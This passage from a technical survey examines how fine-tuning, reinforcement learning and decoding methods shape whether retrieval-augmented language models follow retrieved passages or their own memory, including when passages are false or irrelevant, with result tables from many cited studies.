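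CANOE beat supervised fine-tuning in every row of the table, with both trained on the same 10,000 examples. Reinforcement learning may not be the reason, because the supervised model was trained only on short answers, and CANOE reasoned before answering in the test. A fairer baseline would also be trained on written-out reasoning.

Reasoning by itself can make models either more or less faithful. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Qwen3.6-27B answered 28% of questions whose passages lacked the key information with its reasoning mode off, and 57% with it on. For the smaller Qwen3.5-9B, the rate fell from 32% to 17%. In the same study, the mix of training examples had a strong effect on models trained with GRPO. More answerable examples led to more unsupported answers, and more unanswerable ones led to more needless refusals, the same trade-off that appears in supervised training.

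Rewarding only correct answers can make a model less faithful. In *GRACE* (2026), it raised the accuracy of a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model but lowered the faithfulness of its reasoning steps from 67.7 to 63.6, as scored by a judge model. Adding a reward for faithful steps improved both. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) also rewards individual steps, and reports average gains over the best baseline of 7.3% in accuracy but only 1.7% in faithfulness. Its baselines included supervised fine-tuning and ordinary GRPO. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) uses a model to judge whether the context supports the answer, even if the answer seems false. Combining this judgement with a reward for exact answers improved results on FaithEval's false passages but slightly lowered ordinary accuracy.

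### Rewarding the truth instead

When a passage is wrong, Knowledgeable-R1 aims for nearly the opposite of Context-DPO. It rewards the true answer, so the model should use its memory to resist a false passage. *Resisting Contextual Interference in RAG via Parametric-Knowledge Reinforcement* (2025) introduced the method because a model reading a persuasive false passage may never try its remembered answer.

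The method therefore has the model answer some questions without the passage. It then measures the probability of those answers with the passage in the prompt, and compares their rewards with the rewards of answers written from the passage. If the remembered answer is true and the passage's answer is false, training makes the remembered answer more likely even when the passage is present. The method also reduces the penalty for remembered answers that turn out worse, so that the model doesn't stop using its memory too quickly.

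The table shows the percentage of true answers from Qwen2.5-7B on ConFiQA questions, with true passages and with false ones. All three trained versions were trained for one pass over the same data.

| Version | One fact: true passage | One fact: false passage | Several facts: true passage | Several facts: false passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained, no passage | 31.7 | 32.3 | 24.7 | 25.8 |
| Untrained | 74.4 | 11.3 | 66.4 | 8.1 |
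| Supervised fine-tuning | 74.7 | 22.0 | 77.7 | 21.1 |
| GRPO | 80.0 | 26.0 | 77.4 | 19.7 |
| Knowledgeable-R1 | 80.9 | 29.4 | 75.5 | 37.3 |

Ordinary GRPO did only slightly better than supervised fine-tuning overall, so most of the gain on false passages with several facts came from the remembered answers that Knowledgeable-R1 adds to training. The trained model did better with those passages than the untrained model did with no passage, so training must have improved its recall or taught it facts that recur in the test, as well as helping it resist false text.

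The cases that matter most for outdated memory are those where the passage is right and the model's own answer is wrong. Knowledgeable-R1 got 69.1% of these right on questions with several facts, compared with 72.2% for GRPO. On single-fact questions it did slightly better than GRPO, with 73.1% against 72.0%. Knowledgeable-R1 therefore seems to lose little accuracy in these cases, but half the training passages were false, and the model may have learned to spot their edited text instead of judging whether they were true.

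### When reinforcement learning can't find the right answer

GRPO learns nothing from a group in which every attempt fails, which could be a serious problem if a model almost always answers from memory. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied this in a text game where they controlled both what the model had learned and how strong the new evidence was. A key normally opens a chest, but fails 20% of the time by chance. In a small share of games the lock has changed, and only a hammer works. After k failures of the key, the probability that the lock has changed is

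π(k) = ν / (ν + (1 − ν) · 0.2ᵏ)

where ν is the share of games with a changed lock. If ν is 5%, the probability is 21% after one failure and 57% after two. With one attempt left, the hammer is the better choice once the probability passes about 44%.

The researchers trained small models from scratch on 9 million games by a player that switched to the hammer with these probabilities. Before reinforcement learning, the models nearly matched the player, choosing the hammer 22% of the time after one failure and 56% after two. Afterwards, they chose it 10% and 77% of the time. Reinforcement learning had done more than strengthen what the models had already learned. It had made them more decisive, so they kept to the key more often when the evidence was weak and abandoned it more often when the evidence was strong.

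The result changed when the training games rarely showed the switch. When the hammer appeared in 1 of 23 decisions after two failures, 9 of 10 runs with small groups learned to switch. When it appeared in 1 of 232 decisions or fewer, none of 90 runs did, and the models became even less likely to try it. The expected number of groups with at least one winning switch predicted success, and about 35 such groups gave a run even odds of learning. More training could therefore help in the 1-in-232 case, where 15 of 20 runs succeeded with four to eight times as much.

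Suppose a model follows the passage in 1% of its attempts. About 7.7% of groups of eight would then contain a success, so 35 successes would take about 450 groups. If the model followed the passage in only 0.1% of attempts, 35 successes would take about 4,400 groups. The threshold of 35 applies to this game and to models with at most 85 million parameters, so it isn't a reliable estimate for RAG. Even so, it may help to count how often the untrained model follows the passage before starting reinforcement learning.

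### Learning when to search

Reinforcement learning can also teach a model when to search and what to search for. *Search-R1* (2025) lets a model alternate between reasoning and calling a search engine as many times as needed. Two models trained this way outperformed RAG baselines with the same retriever, training data and starting models by an average of 41% and 20% in relative terms. *ReSearch* (2025) trains a similar system with GRPO, without any examples of reasoning to imitate. *An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (2025) describes not needing such examples as the main advantage over supervised methods such as Self-RAG, which need high-quality demonstrations that are hard to produce in large numbers.

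These gains are evidence that the models search and answer better, but not that they are more faithful to the passages. Like the supervised loss, a reward for the final answer alone doesn't depend on whether the answer came from a passage or from memory. Outdated reference answers can also teach a model to ignore newer pages, as with RA-DIT.

### Contrasting answers with and without the passage

Context-aware decoding changes how a model chooses each token and needs no training. The system computes the scores of possible next tokens twice, with and without the passage, and combines them:

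adjusted score = (1 + α) · score with the passage − α · score without it

Suppose "Okafor" scores 3 and "Lind" 2 with the Norvale report, and 4 and 0 without it. With α at 0.5, "Okafor" gets 2.5 and "Lind" 3, so the model switches to the passage's answer. Running the model twice for each token takes more computation, and the method doesn't always work. In *Continuously Steering LLMs Sensitivity to Contextual Knowledge with Proxy Models*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested it on two-option questions, using a score out of 100 that gives harder conflicts more weight. On one set of questions, it raised Qwen2.5-72B from 42.6 to 67.7 but lowered Llama-3-70B from 38.1 to 37.0. A better prompt was more dependable, raising Qwen to 52.3 and Llama to 53.1. The researchers' own method fine-tunes two small models, one to follow passages and one to follow memory, and adds the difference between their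 token scores to the large model's. With this method, Qwen reached 89.3 and Llama 66.7.

### Which comparisons are fair?

None of these studies makes a fully fair comparison, which would use the same starting model, examples, amount of training, prompt and scoring for each method. The Knowledgeable-R1 experiment comes close in comparing supervised fine-tuning with GRPO, but it rewards truth rather than faithfulness to the passages. Si's supervised baseline has the right data but lacks CANOE's reasoning. The supervised baseline in the Context-DPO paper is the least informative because the training had so little effect.

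The best evidence on faithfulness itself comes from *Context-Grounding Gains Are Mediated by Pre-existing Machinery* (Gupta and Gupta, 2026). They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with nine recipes and tested every version on the same 1,089 facts that the original model knew. Each fact was contradicted by a false passage. Before training, when the model gave either the passage's answer or its own, it chose the passage's 55.8% of the time. The table shows the average change over four training runs.

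| Recipe | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|
| GRPO, rewarding correct answers to ordinary questions | +0.6 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, KAFT-style mix | +4.7 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, 78% conflicts | +6.3 |
| DPO on ConFiQA pairs | +9.2 |

DPO beat the better supervised recipe by 2.9 points, but some of that lead may come from extra training. DPO made three passes over 4,500 pairs, while supervised fine-tuning made two passes over 1,500 examples. DPO reached 96.4% on ConFiQA, the source of its training pairs. The KAFT-style mix reached 90.4% without training on ConFiQA pairs, although only 52 of its answers clearly took one side or the other.

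GRPO raised the model's score on ordinary multi-step questions from 44.2 to 56.3, but it didn't make the model follow conflicting passages more often. In a single run, a version that directly rewarded the passage's false answer gained only 0.8 points. GRPO added only 0.1 points even after Gupta and Gupta used supervised fine-tuning to make successful attempts more common, so a shortage of successes doesn't seem to explain the result. They limit their conclusion to the recipes they tested, and CANOE's results suggest that larger models and better-designed rewards can do more.

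Supervised fine-tuning and DPO seem to strengthen the same ability. Before training the model, Gupta and Gupta found a direction in its hidden states that separated cases where it followed the passage from cases where it followed its memory. Subtracting this direction from the trained models removed most of the gain from either method. Adding it to the original model produced about a third of DPO's gain without any training. After DPO, scores on the ordinary multi-step questions didn't change in the 1.5-billion-parameter model, but they fell by 3 points in a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model and by 9.5 in a Llama model of the same size.

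## What happens when the retrieved passage is wrong or beside the point?

The main objection to training models to rely on retrieved passages is that they will probably follow false ones too. The objection applies to methods such as Context-DPO and CANOE because they reward models for accepting false passages.

Models are easy to mislead even without such training. Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *MisleadQA*, added misleading passages to questions that models answered correctly from memory. A false passage made the models switch to its wrong answer in 75.4% of cases. A true passage about a different person, place or time did so in 29.3%. For the Norvale question, such a true passage could be an article naming the head of one of the company's subsidiaries. Adding a correct passage nearly removed the effect of true but misplaced passages, but false ones still misled the models 21.0% of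 the time. Instructing models to stay faithful to the context reduced the errors mainly by making them decline to answer, and it lowered accuracy even when the correct passage was in the prompt.

Small models seem especially vulnerable to misleading passages. In *Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (2026), three small models answering questions from such passages repeated the planted answer 59.6% of the time and gave the right one only 4.3% of the time. But in *When Context Misleads* (2026), larger Qwen3 base models were generally worse than smaller ones at resisting misleading context, although worked examples in the prompt caused most of that effect.

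### Who is responsible for a false passage?

On one view, the model should treat the passage as the authority and report its contents, and whoever runs the retriever should make sure those contents are right. This suits questions about a contract, a patient's record or a company's own manuals, where the user wants to know what is in the document and the model has little relevant memory. It also makes wrong answers easier to trace to a document that someone can correct.

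On the other view, the model should weigh the passage against its memory. *To Trust or Not to Trust?* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls this situated faithfulness, which means giving the correct answer whether or not the passage is correct. This approach suits an assistant that searches the open web, where pages can be mistaken, satirical or planted by an attacker. *ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) cites Google's AI search summaries, which included advice to eat rocks and put glue on pizza, presumably because of such pages.

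### When does following the passage pay?

Which view produces more correct answers depends on how often each source is right when the two disagree. Suppose for now that one of them always is. Let q be the share of knowledge conflicts in which the passage is right, and r the model's context reliance. If the model follows right and wrong passages equally often, its accuracy on the conflicts is

A = q · r + (1 − q) · (1 − r) = (1 − q) + (2q − 1) · r

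Accuracy rises with context reliance if the passage is right in more than half of conflicts, and falls if it is right in less than half. For example, if training raises context reliance from 50% to 90%, accuracy rises from 50% to 74% when the passage is right in 80% of conflicts, but falls to 34% when it is right in only 30%.

Both sources can also be wrong. Lind may have left Norvale since the March report, while the model still remembers Okafor. Let a be the share of conflicts in which only the passage is right and b the share in which only memory is right. In the remaining conflicts neither is, and

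A = a · r + b · (1 − r) = b + (a − b) · r

When the passage and the model's memory conflict, relying more on the passage helps whenever it is right more often than memory, even if it is right less than half the time. If the passage is right in 40% of conflicts and memory in 20%, the same training raises accuracy from 30% to 38%. The most the model could reach by choosing between the two is 60%. Both are wrong in the other 40% of conflicts, where the best the model can do is abstain.

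Even with a good retriever, the passage may not be right in most of its conflicts with the model's memory. Suppose 95% of passages are right, the model's memory is right on 80% of questions, and the errors are independent. The passage alone is then right on 19% of questions and memory alone on 4%, so the passage is right in 83% of the conflicts where one of them is right. If a better model's memory is also right 95% of the time, each is right in half of those conflicts. The case for following passages therefore weakens as models learn more, except on facts that changed after their training.

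### Models can partly tell right passages from wrong ones

The formulas assume that a model follows right and wrong passages at the same rate. ClashEval shows that models follow right passages more often than wrong ones. Wu and colleagues collected 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places, each with a document containing the answer. They then altered the answers by varying amounts, for example multiplying a number by anything from 0.1 to 10. The table gives the results, in percent, for conflicts in which only one source was right. All six models are from 2024 or earlier.

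| Model | Passage right: follows it | Passage wrong: keeps its correct answer | Passage wrong: follows it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus | 90.1 | 58.5 | 31.3 |
| Claude Sonnet | 88.1 | 43.6 | 40.1 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 86.0 | 38.8 | 49.0 |
| GPT-4o | 90.3 | 32.7 | 60.8 |
| GPT-3.5 | 84.1 | 23.7 | 62.6 |
| Llama 3 | 79.3 | 20.8 | 52.9 |

A model that can already tell right passages from wrong ones has more to lose from training that makes it follow all of them. A version of GPT-4o that followed every passage and never misread one would gain 9.7 points where the passage is right and lose 32.7 where it is wrong. The change would improve accuracy overall only if the passage were right in more than 77% of the conflicts where either it or the model's own answer is right. For Claude Opus, the threshold is 86%. With the retriever in the earlier example, the passage is right in 83% of these conflicts,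 so the change would slightly help GPT-4o and slightly hurt Claude Opus.

Whether a model follows a passage seems to depend partly on how plausible the passage's answer is, which protects users much better from absurd errors than from believable ones. GPT-4o's own answer for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine for agitation was 20 mg, but the document's correct figure was 30 mg. The model answered 30 mg when given the correct document and 45 mg when the figure was changed to 45, but it answered 20 mg when the figure was changed to 300.

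Models also followed the passage less often when they were more confident in their own answer. Wu and colleagues used this to improve the answers without any training. They ranked the probability of the model's closed-book answer among those of other closed-book answers, did the same for its answer from the passage, and kept whichever ranked higher. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 61.5% to 75.4%. But by their measure, the rate at which it kept its own wrong answer despite a correct passage also rose, from 2.1% to 8.5%.

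### Training with irrelevant passages

Irrelevant passages can also mislead models. Without a passage, Llama-2-13B correctly answered that Steve Burton plays Jason in the soap opera "General Hospital". It answered incorrectly when given a passage about an actor called Jason who plays a character called Cooper. In *Making Retrieval-Augmented Language Models Robust to Irrelevant Context*, Yoran, Wolfson and colleagues (2023) examined such errors on the Natural Questions dataset. The wrong answer appeared in the passage in 77% of errors with low-ranked search results and 37% of errors with passages retrieved for a different question.

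They fine-tuned Llama-2-13B on a mix of passages, using only 1,000 examples for Natural Questions. Each passage was equally likely to be the top search result, a low-ranked result or a random passage (the top result for a different question). The target was always the true answer. The table compares this model with one trained on the same questions without passages and one trained only on top results. Scores are exact matches for Natural Questions and word overlap for 2WikiMultihopQA, both out of 100.

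| Passage in the test | Natural Questions: no passages | Top results | Mix | 2WikiMultihopQA: no passages | Top results | Mix |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.1 | – | – | 42.2 | – | – |
| Top result | 42.8 | 46.3 | 45.7 | 64.6 | 66.7 | 66.9 |
| Low-ranked result | 37.0 | 38.2 | 37.9 | 40.8 | 43.9 | 45.0 |
| Random | 31.1 | 31.4 | 33.8 | 40.4 | 37.5 | 41.6 |

With random passages, the model trained on the mix did almost as well as a model that saw no passage, and it lost little or nothing with good ones. Its advantage over a model trained only on top results came mostly with random passages, averaging 3.2 points across three datasets, compared with 0.4 for low-ranked passages and 0.2 for top results. Real retrievers rarely return passages on a completely different subject, so the largest gain came in the least realistic test. Top results often lack the answer too, which may be why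 training on them alone taught the model most of what it needed.

To avoid teaching their model, Ret-Robust, to guess, Yoran and colleagues dropped questions that GPT-3 couldn't answer from memory. But GPT-3 is more than ten times the size of Ret-Robust, so it could probably answer some questions that Ret-Robust couldn't. This may help explain why Ret-Robust never abstained in the *Divide-Then-Align* tests.

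They also tried adding a filter without tuning the model. A small separate model checked whether the passage supported the answer, and if it didn't, the system used the closed-book answer instead. On 2WikiMultihopQA, this raised the untuned model's score from 17.5 to 32.0 with random passages but lowered it from 53.1 to 39.0 with top results. The researchers checked by hand some cases where the passage had helped. In about half of them, the filter had missed real support, and in many of the others, the model had combined the passage with its memory.

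### Damage to other tasks

In *Conflict-Aware Soft Prompting for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Choi, Park and colleagues (2025) repeated the Ret-Robust training on newer models with the original code and data. The training again improved question answering, but it lowered scores on tasks it didn't cover. The table also includes their own method, CARE. TruthfulQA contains questions that invite common misconceptions and is scored by word overlap with a reference answer. FactKG contains claims to be judged true or false. The other columns give the percentage of responses that contain the correct answer.

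| Model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions | TruthfulQA | FactKG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, untuned | 41.9 | 65.9 | 37.2 | 27.7 | 63.9 |
| Ret-Robust | 45.9 | 71.9 | 41.2 | 15.2 | 58.3 |
| CARE | 44.7 | 69.6 | 43.2 | 27.9 | 63.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, untuned | 44.7 | 68.4 | 37.7 | 24.7 | 66.1 |
| Ret-Robust | 46.1 | 72.6 | 38.0 | 8.1 | 64.4 |
| CARE | 46.5 | 70.0 | 44.5 | 26.4 | 68.6 |

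The TruthfulQA scores exaggerate the damage. In one example, the model is asked what the lines on your palm mean, and the retriever returns an article about the song "Lines on Palms". The untuned model discusses the lines on the singer's palm. Ret-Robust correctly answers that they don't mean anything, but such a short answer shares few words with a long reference answer, which lowers its score. The damage on FactKG looks more real. When asked to check a claim that an American astronaut was born in Karlsruhe, Ret-Robust had learned to answer questions so thoroughly that it treated the claim as a question, replying "Neil Armstrong" and then "True".

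CARE avoids this by leaving the answering model's weights unchanged. A second copy of the model, the context assessor, reads the question and the passage and turns them into 16 embeddings. The answering model receives these embeddings in place of the passage. The assessor first learns to pack passages into embeddings from which the answering model can reconstruct the text. Its later training depends on what the answering model knows:

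- If the model can't answer a question from memory, the assessor gets a passage that contains the answer.
- If it can, the assessor gets a passage on the same subject that lacks the answer.

The loss for this later training is

L = L_answer + λ · L_match

where L_answer is the usual loss on the true answer and λ sets the weight of the other term. L_match compares the answering model's token probabilities with a target. For a helpful passage, the target is what the model would predict after reading the full text. For an unhelpful one, it is what the model would predict with no passage. The embeddings of an unhelpful passage should therefore leave the model's closed-book answer alone, which is also KAFT's goal for irrelevant passages.

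The training needs both helpful and unhelpful passages. Removing the unhelpful ones lowered accuracy from 76.6% to 69.6% on questions that Mistral could already answer. Removing the helpful ones lowered it from 29.1% to 7.1% on questions that Mistral couldn't answer. But CARE's unhelpful passages merely lack the answer, so these results don't show how well it resists a convincing false passage. The assessor raises the time per question only slightly, from 1.07 to 1.19 seconds. Choi and colleagues warn that 16 embeddings may be too few for long documents.

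### Training with false passages

Lee, Lin and Tan (2025), in *Finetune-RAG*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to choose between a true passage and a false one. Each of their 1,653 examples has a question, a passage from a real document, a fictitious passage written by GPT-4o, and a target answer based only on the real passage. After 20 training steps, accuracy on the test questions rose from 76.97% to 98.18%, as judged by GPT-4o.

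The prompt always contains both the true and the false passage, so there is no separate accuracy for each. The test doesn't show what the model does when it has only the false passage and would need its memory. GPT-4o wrote every false passage in both training and testing, so the model may have learned to recognise its style. The judge also marked an answer as accurate if it added nothing to the true passage, even if it answered only part of the question. The result is good evidence that a model can learn to ignore this kind of false passage when a true one is also present, but it doesn't show that the model can judge what is true.

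Huang and colleagues' work on situated faithfulness reports accuracy separately for true and false passages. Their method has the model answer once from memory and once from the passage, then reason about which answer to trust. To train Llama-3-8B for this, they told it which source was right and had it explain why. They also told it that the wrong source was right and had it argue for that one. They then used DPO to train the model to prefer the explanation for the correct source. The table compares the trained model with the untuned model under an ordinary RAG prompt. The last column is calculated from the other figures and gives the share of passages that must be true for the ordinary prompt to do better.

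| Dataset | True passages: accuracy (%) | False passages: accuracy (%) | Ordinary prompt is better above |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedditQA | 89.8 → 87.5 | 9.7 → 71.6 | 96% |
| TriviaQA | 96.0 → 85.3 | 12.0 → 61.0 | 82% |
| PopQA | 98.3 → 89.3 | 14.3 → 42.7 | 76% |
| Natural Questions | 87.3 → 76.3 | 12.0 → 36.0 | 69% |
| ClashEval | 88.0 → 86.3 | 10.7 → 13.3 | 60% |
| FreshQA | 91.3 → 70.0 | 2.7 → 29.3 | 56% |

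The gains with false passages were large, especially on RedditQA, whose false passages are real Reddit posts with factual mistakes. But accuracy with true passages fell on every dataset. The study's overall score gives true and false passages equal weight, which favours a model that relies less on the passages. If nine in ten passages were true, the ordinary prompt would do better on every dataset except RedditQA.

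The FreshQA result matters most for outdated memory, because many of its questions have answers that change over time. The untuned model answered only 32.7% of them from memory, so there was good reason to rely on the passages. Yet the trained model lost 21.3 points when the passages were true. Training it to discount false passages seems to have made it discount true updates as well. FreshQA and ClashEval were also the only two datasets not used in its training.

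Part of the improvement doesn't require training. Averaged over true and false passages on all six datasets, the ordinary prompt scored 51.0 and the trained model 62.4. A simple rule that used the closed-book answer whenever its probability was above a threshold scored 58.7. In a smaller version of the experiment, training on final answers without the reasoning lowered the average score by 7.5 points, and replacing DPO with supervised fine-tuning lowered it by 5.5.

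In *Parameters vs. Context*, Huang, Sun and colleagues (2026) label each training example by whether the model's memory, the passage or both support the true answer. They train the model to avoid wrong answers taken from a debate between models. They report better resistance to misleading passages, but they leave out every example in which both memory and the passage are wrong. They also found that fine-tuning on conflicts between the two can make a model stop partway through a correct answer, for example at "Fort Dear", so they added a loss term to discourage this.

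### Does forced adherence suppress useful knowledge?

Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *FaithfulRAG*, argue that forcing a model to follow the passage suppresses its own knowledge and so makes it more likely to misread the passage. They tested prompts and decoding methods designed to increase faithfulness, using passages that contradict what models know. The table shows how often, in percent, the models wrongly answered from memory or took the wrong answer from the passage.

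| Method | MuSiQue: from memory | MuSiQue: misread | SQuAD: from memory | SQuAD: misread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary prompt | 13.6 | 5.2 | 16.4 | 7.1 |
| Faithful prompt | 9.0 | 6.4 | 9.0 | 14.1 |
| Faithful decoding | 7.3 | 14.3 | 9.0 | 16.4 |

Misreadings did increase, but suppressed knowledge isn't the only possible reason. A model that stops answering from memory has to read the passage instead, and it will misread some of the harder ones. This could explain the whole increase with the faithful prompt, since misreadings never rose by more than memory answers fell. With faithful decoding, misreadings rose by more than memory answers fell, so the method probably caused new mistakes. Decoding methods such as context-aware decoding alter the score of every token, which could cause mistakes without affecting what the model knows.

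The two decoding methods in the study raised the overall accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B on both datasets but lowered that of Mistral-7B. When the passages agreed with the facts, most methods changed Llama's accuracy by between −4.1 and +0.8 points. The exception was a prompt that made the model refuse many questions.

The conflict tests also can't show a loss of useful knowledge, because they count the passage's false answer as correct. A model that used its knowledge to reject the passage would score zero. The paper's own method has the model write down what it knows, find the related parts of the passage and reason about any differences. With this method, Llama 3.1 8B gave the passage's answer 79.9% of the time on MuSiQue, up from 67.8%, and 86.3% of the time on SQuAD, up from 69.5%. This is evidence that careful comparison helps a model read a passage, but it also makes the model more likely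 to repeat what a false passage says.

The same study has some evidence for the original objection. ChatQA-1.5, which was trained on documents, followed these false passages 75.0% of the time on MuSiQue and 77.0% on SQuAD, more often than Llama 3.1 8B did. It was also less accurate than Llama on RealtimeQA, where some of the passages are irrelevant (56.7% against 67.3%). The two models differ in other ways too, so training on passages may not fully explain these results.
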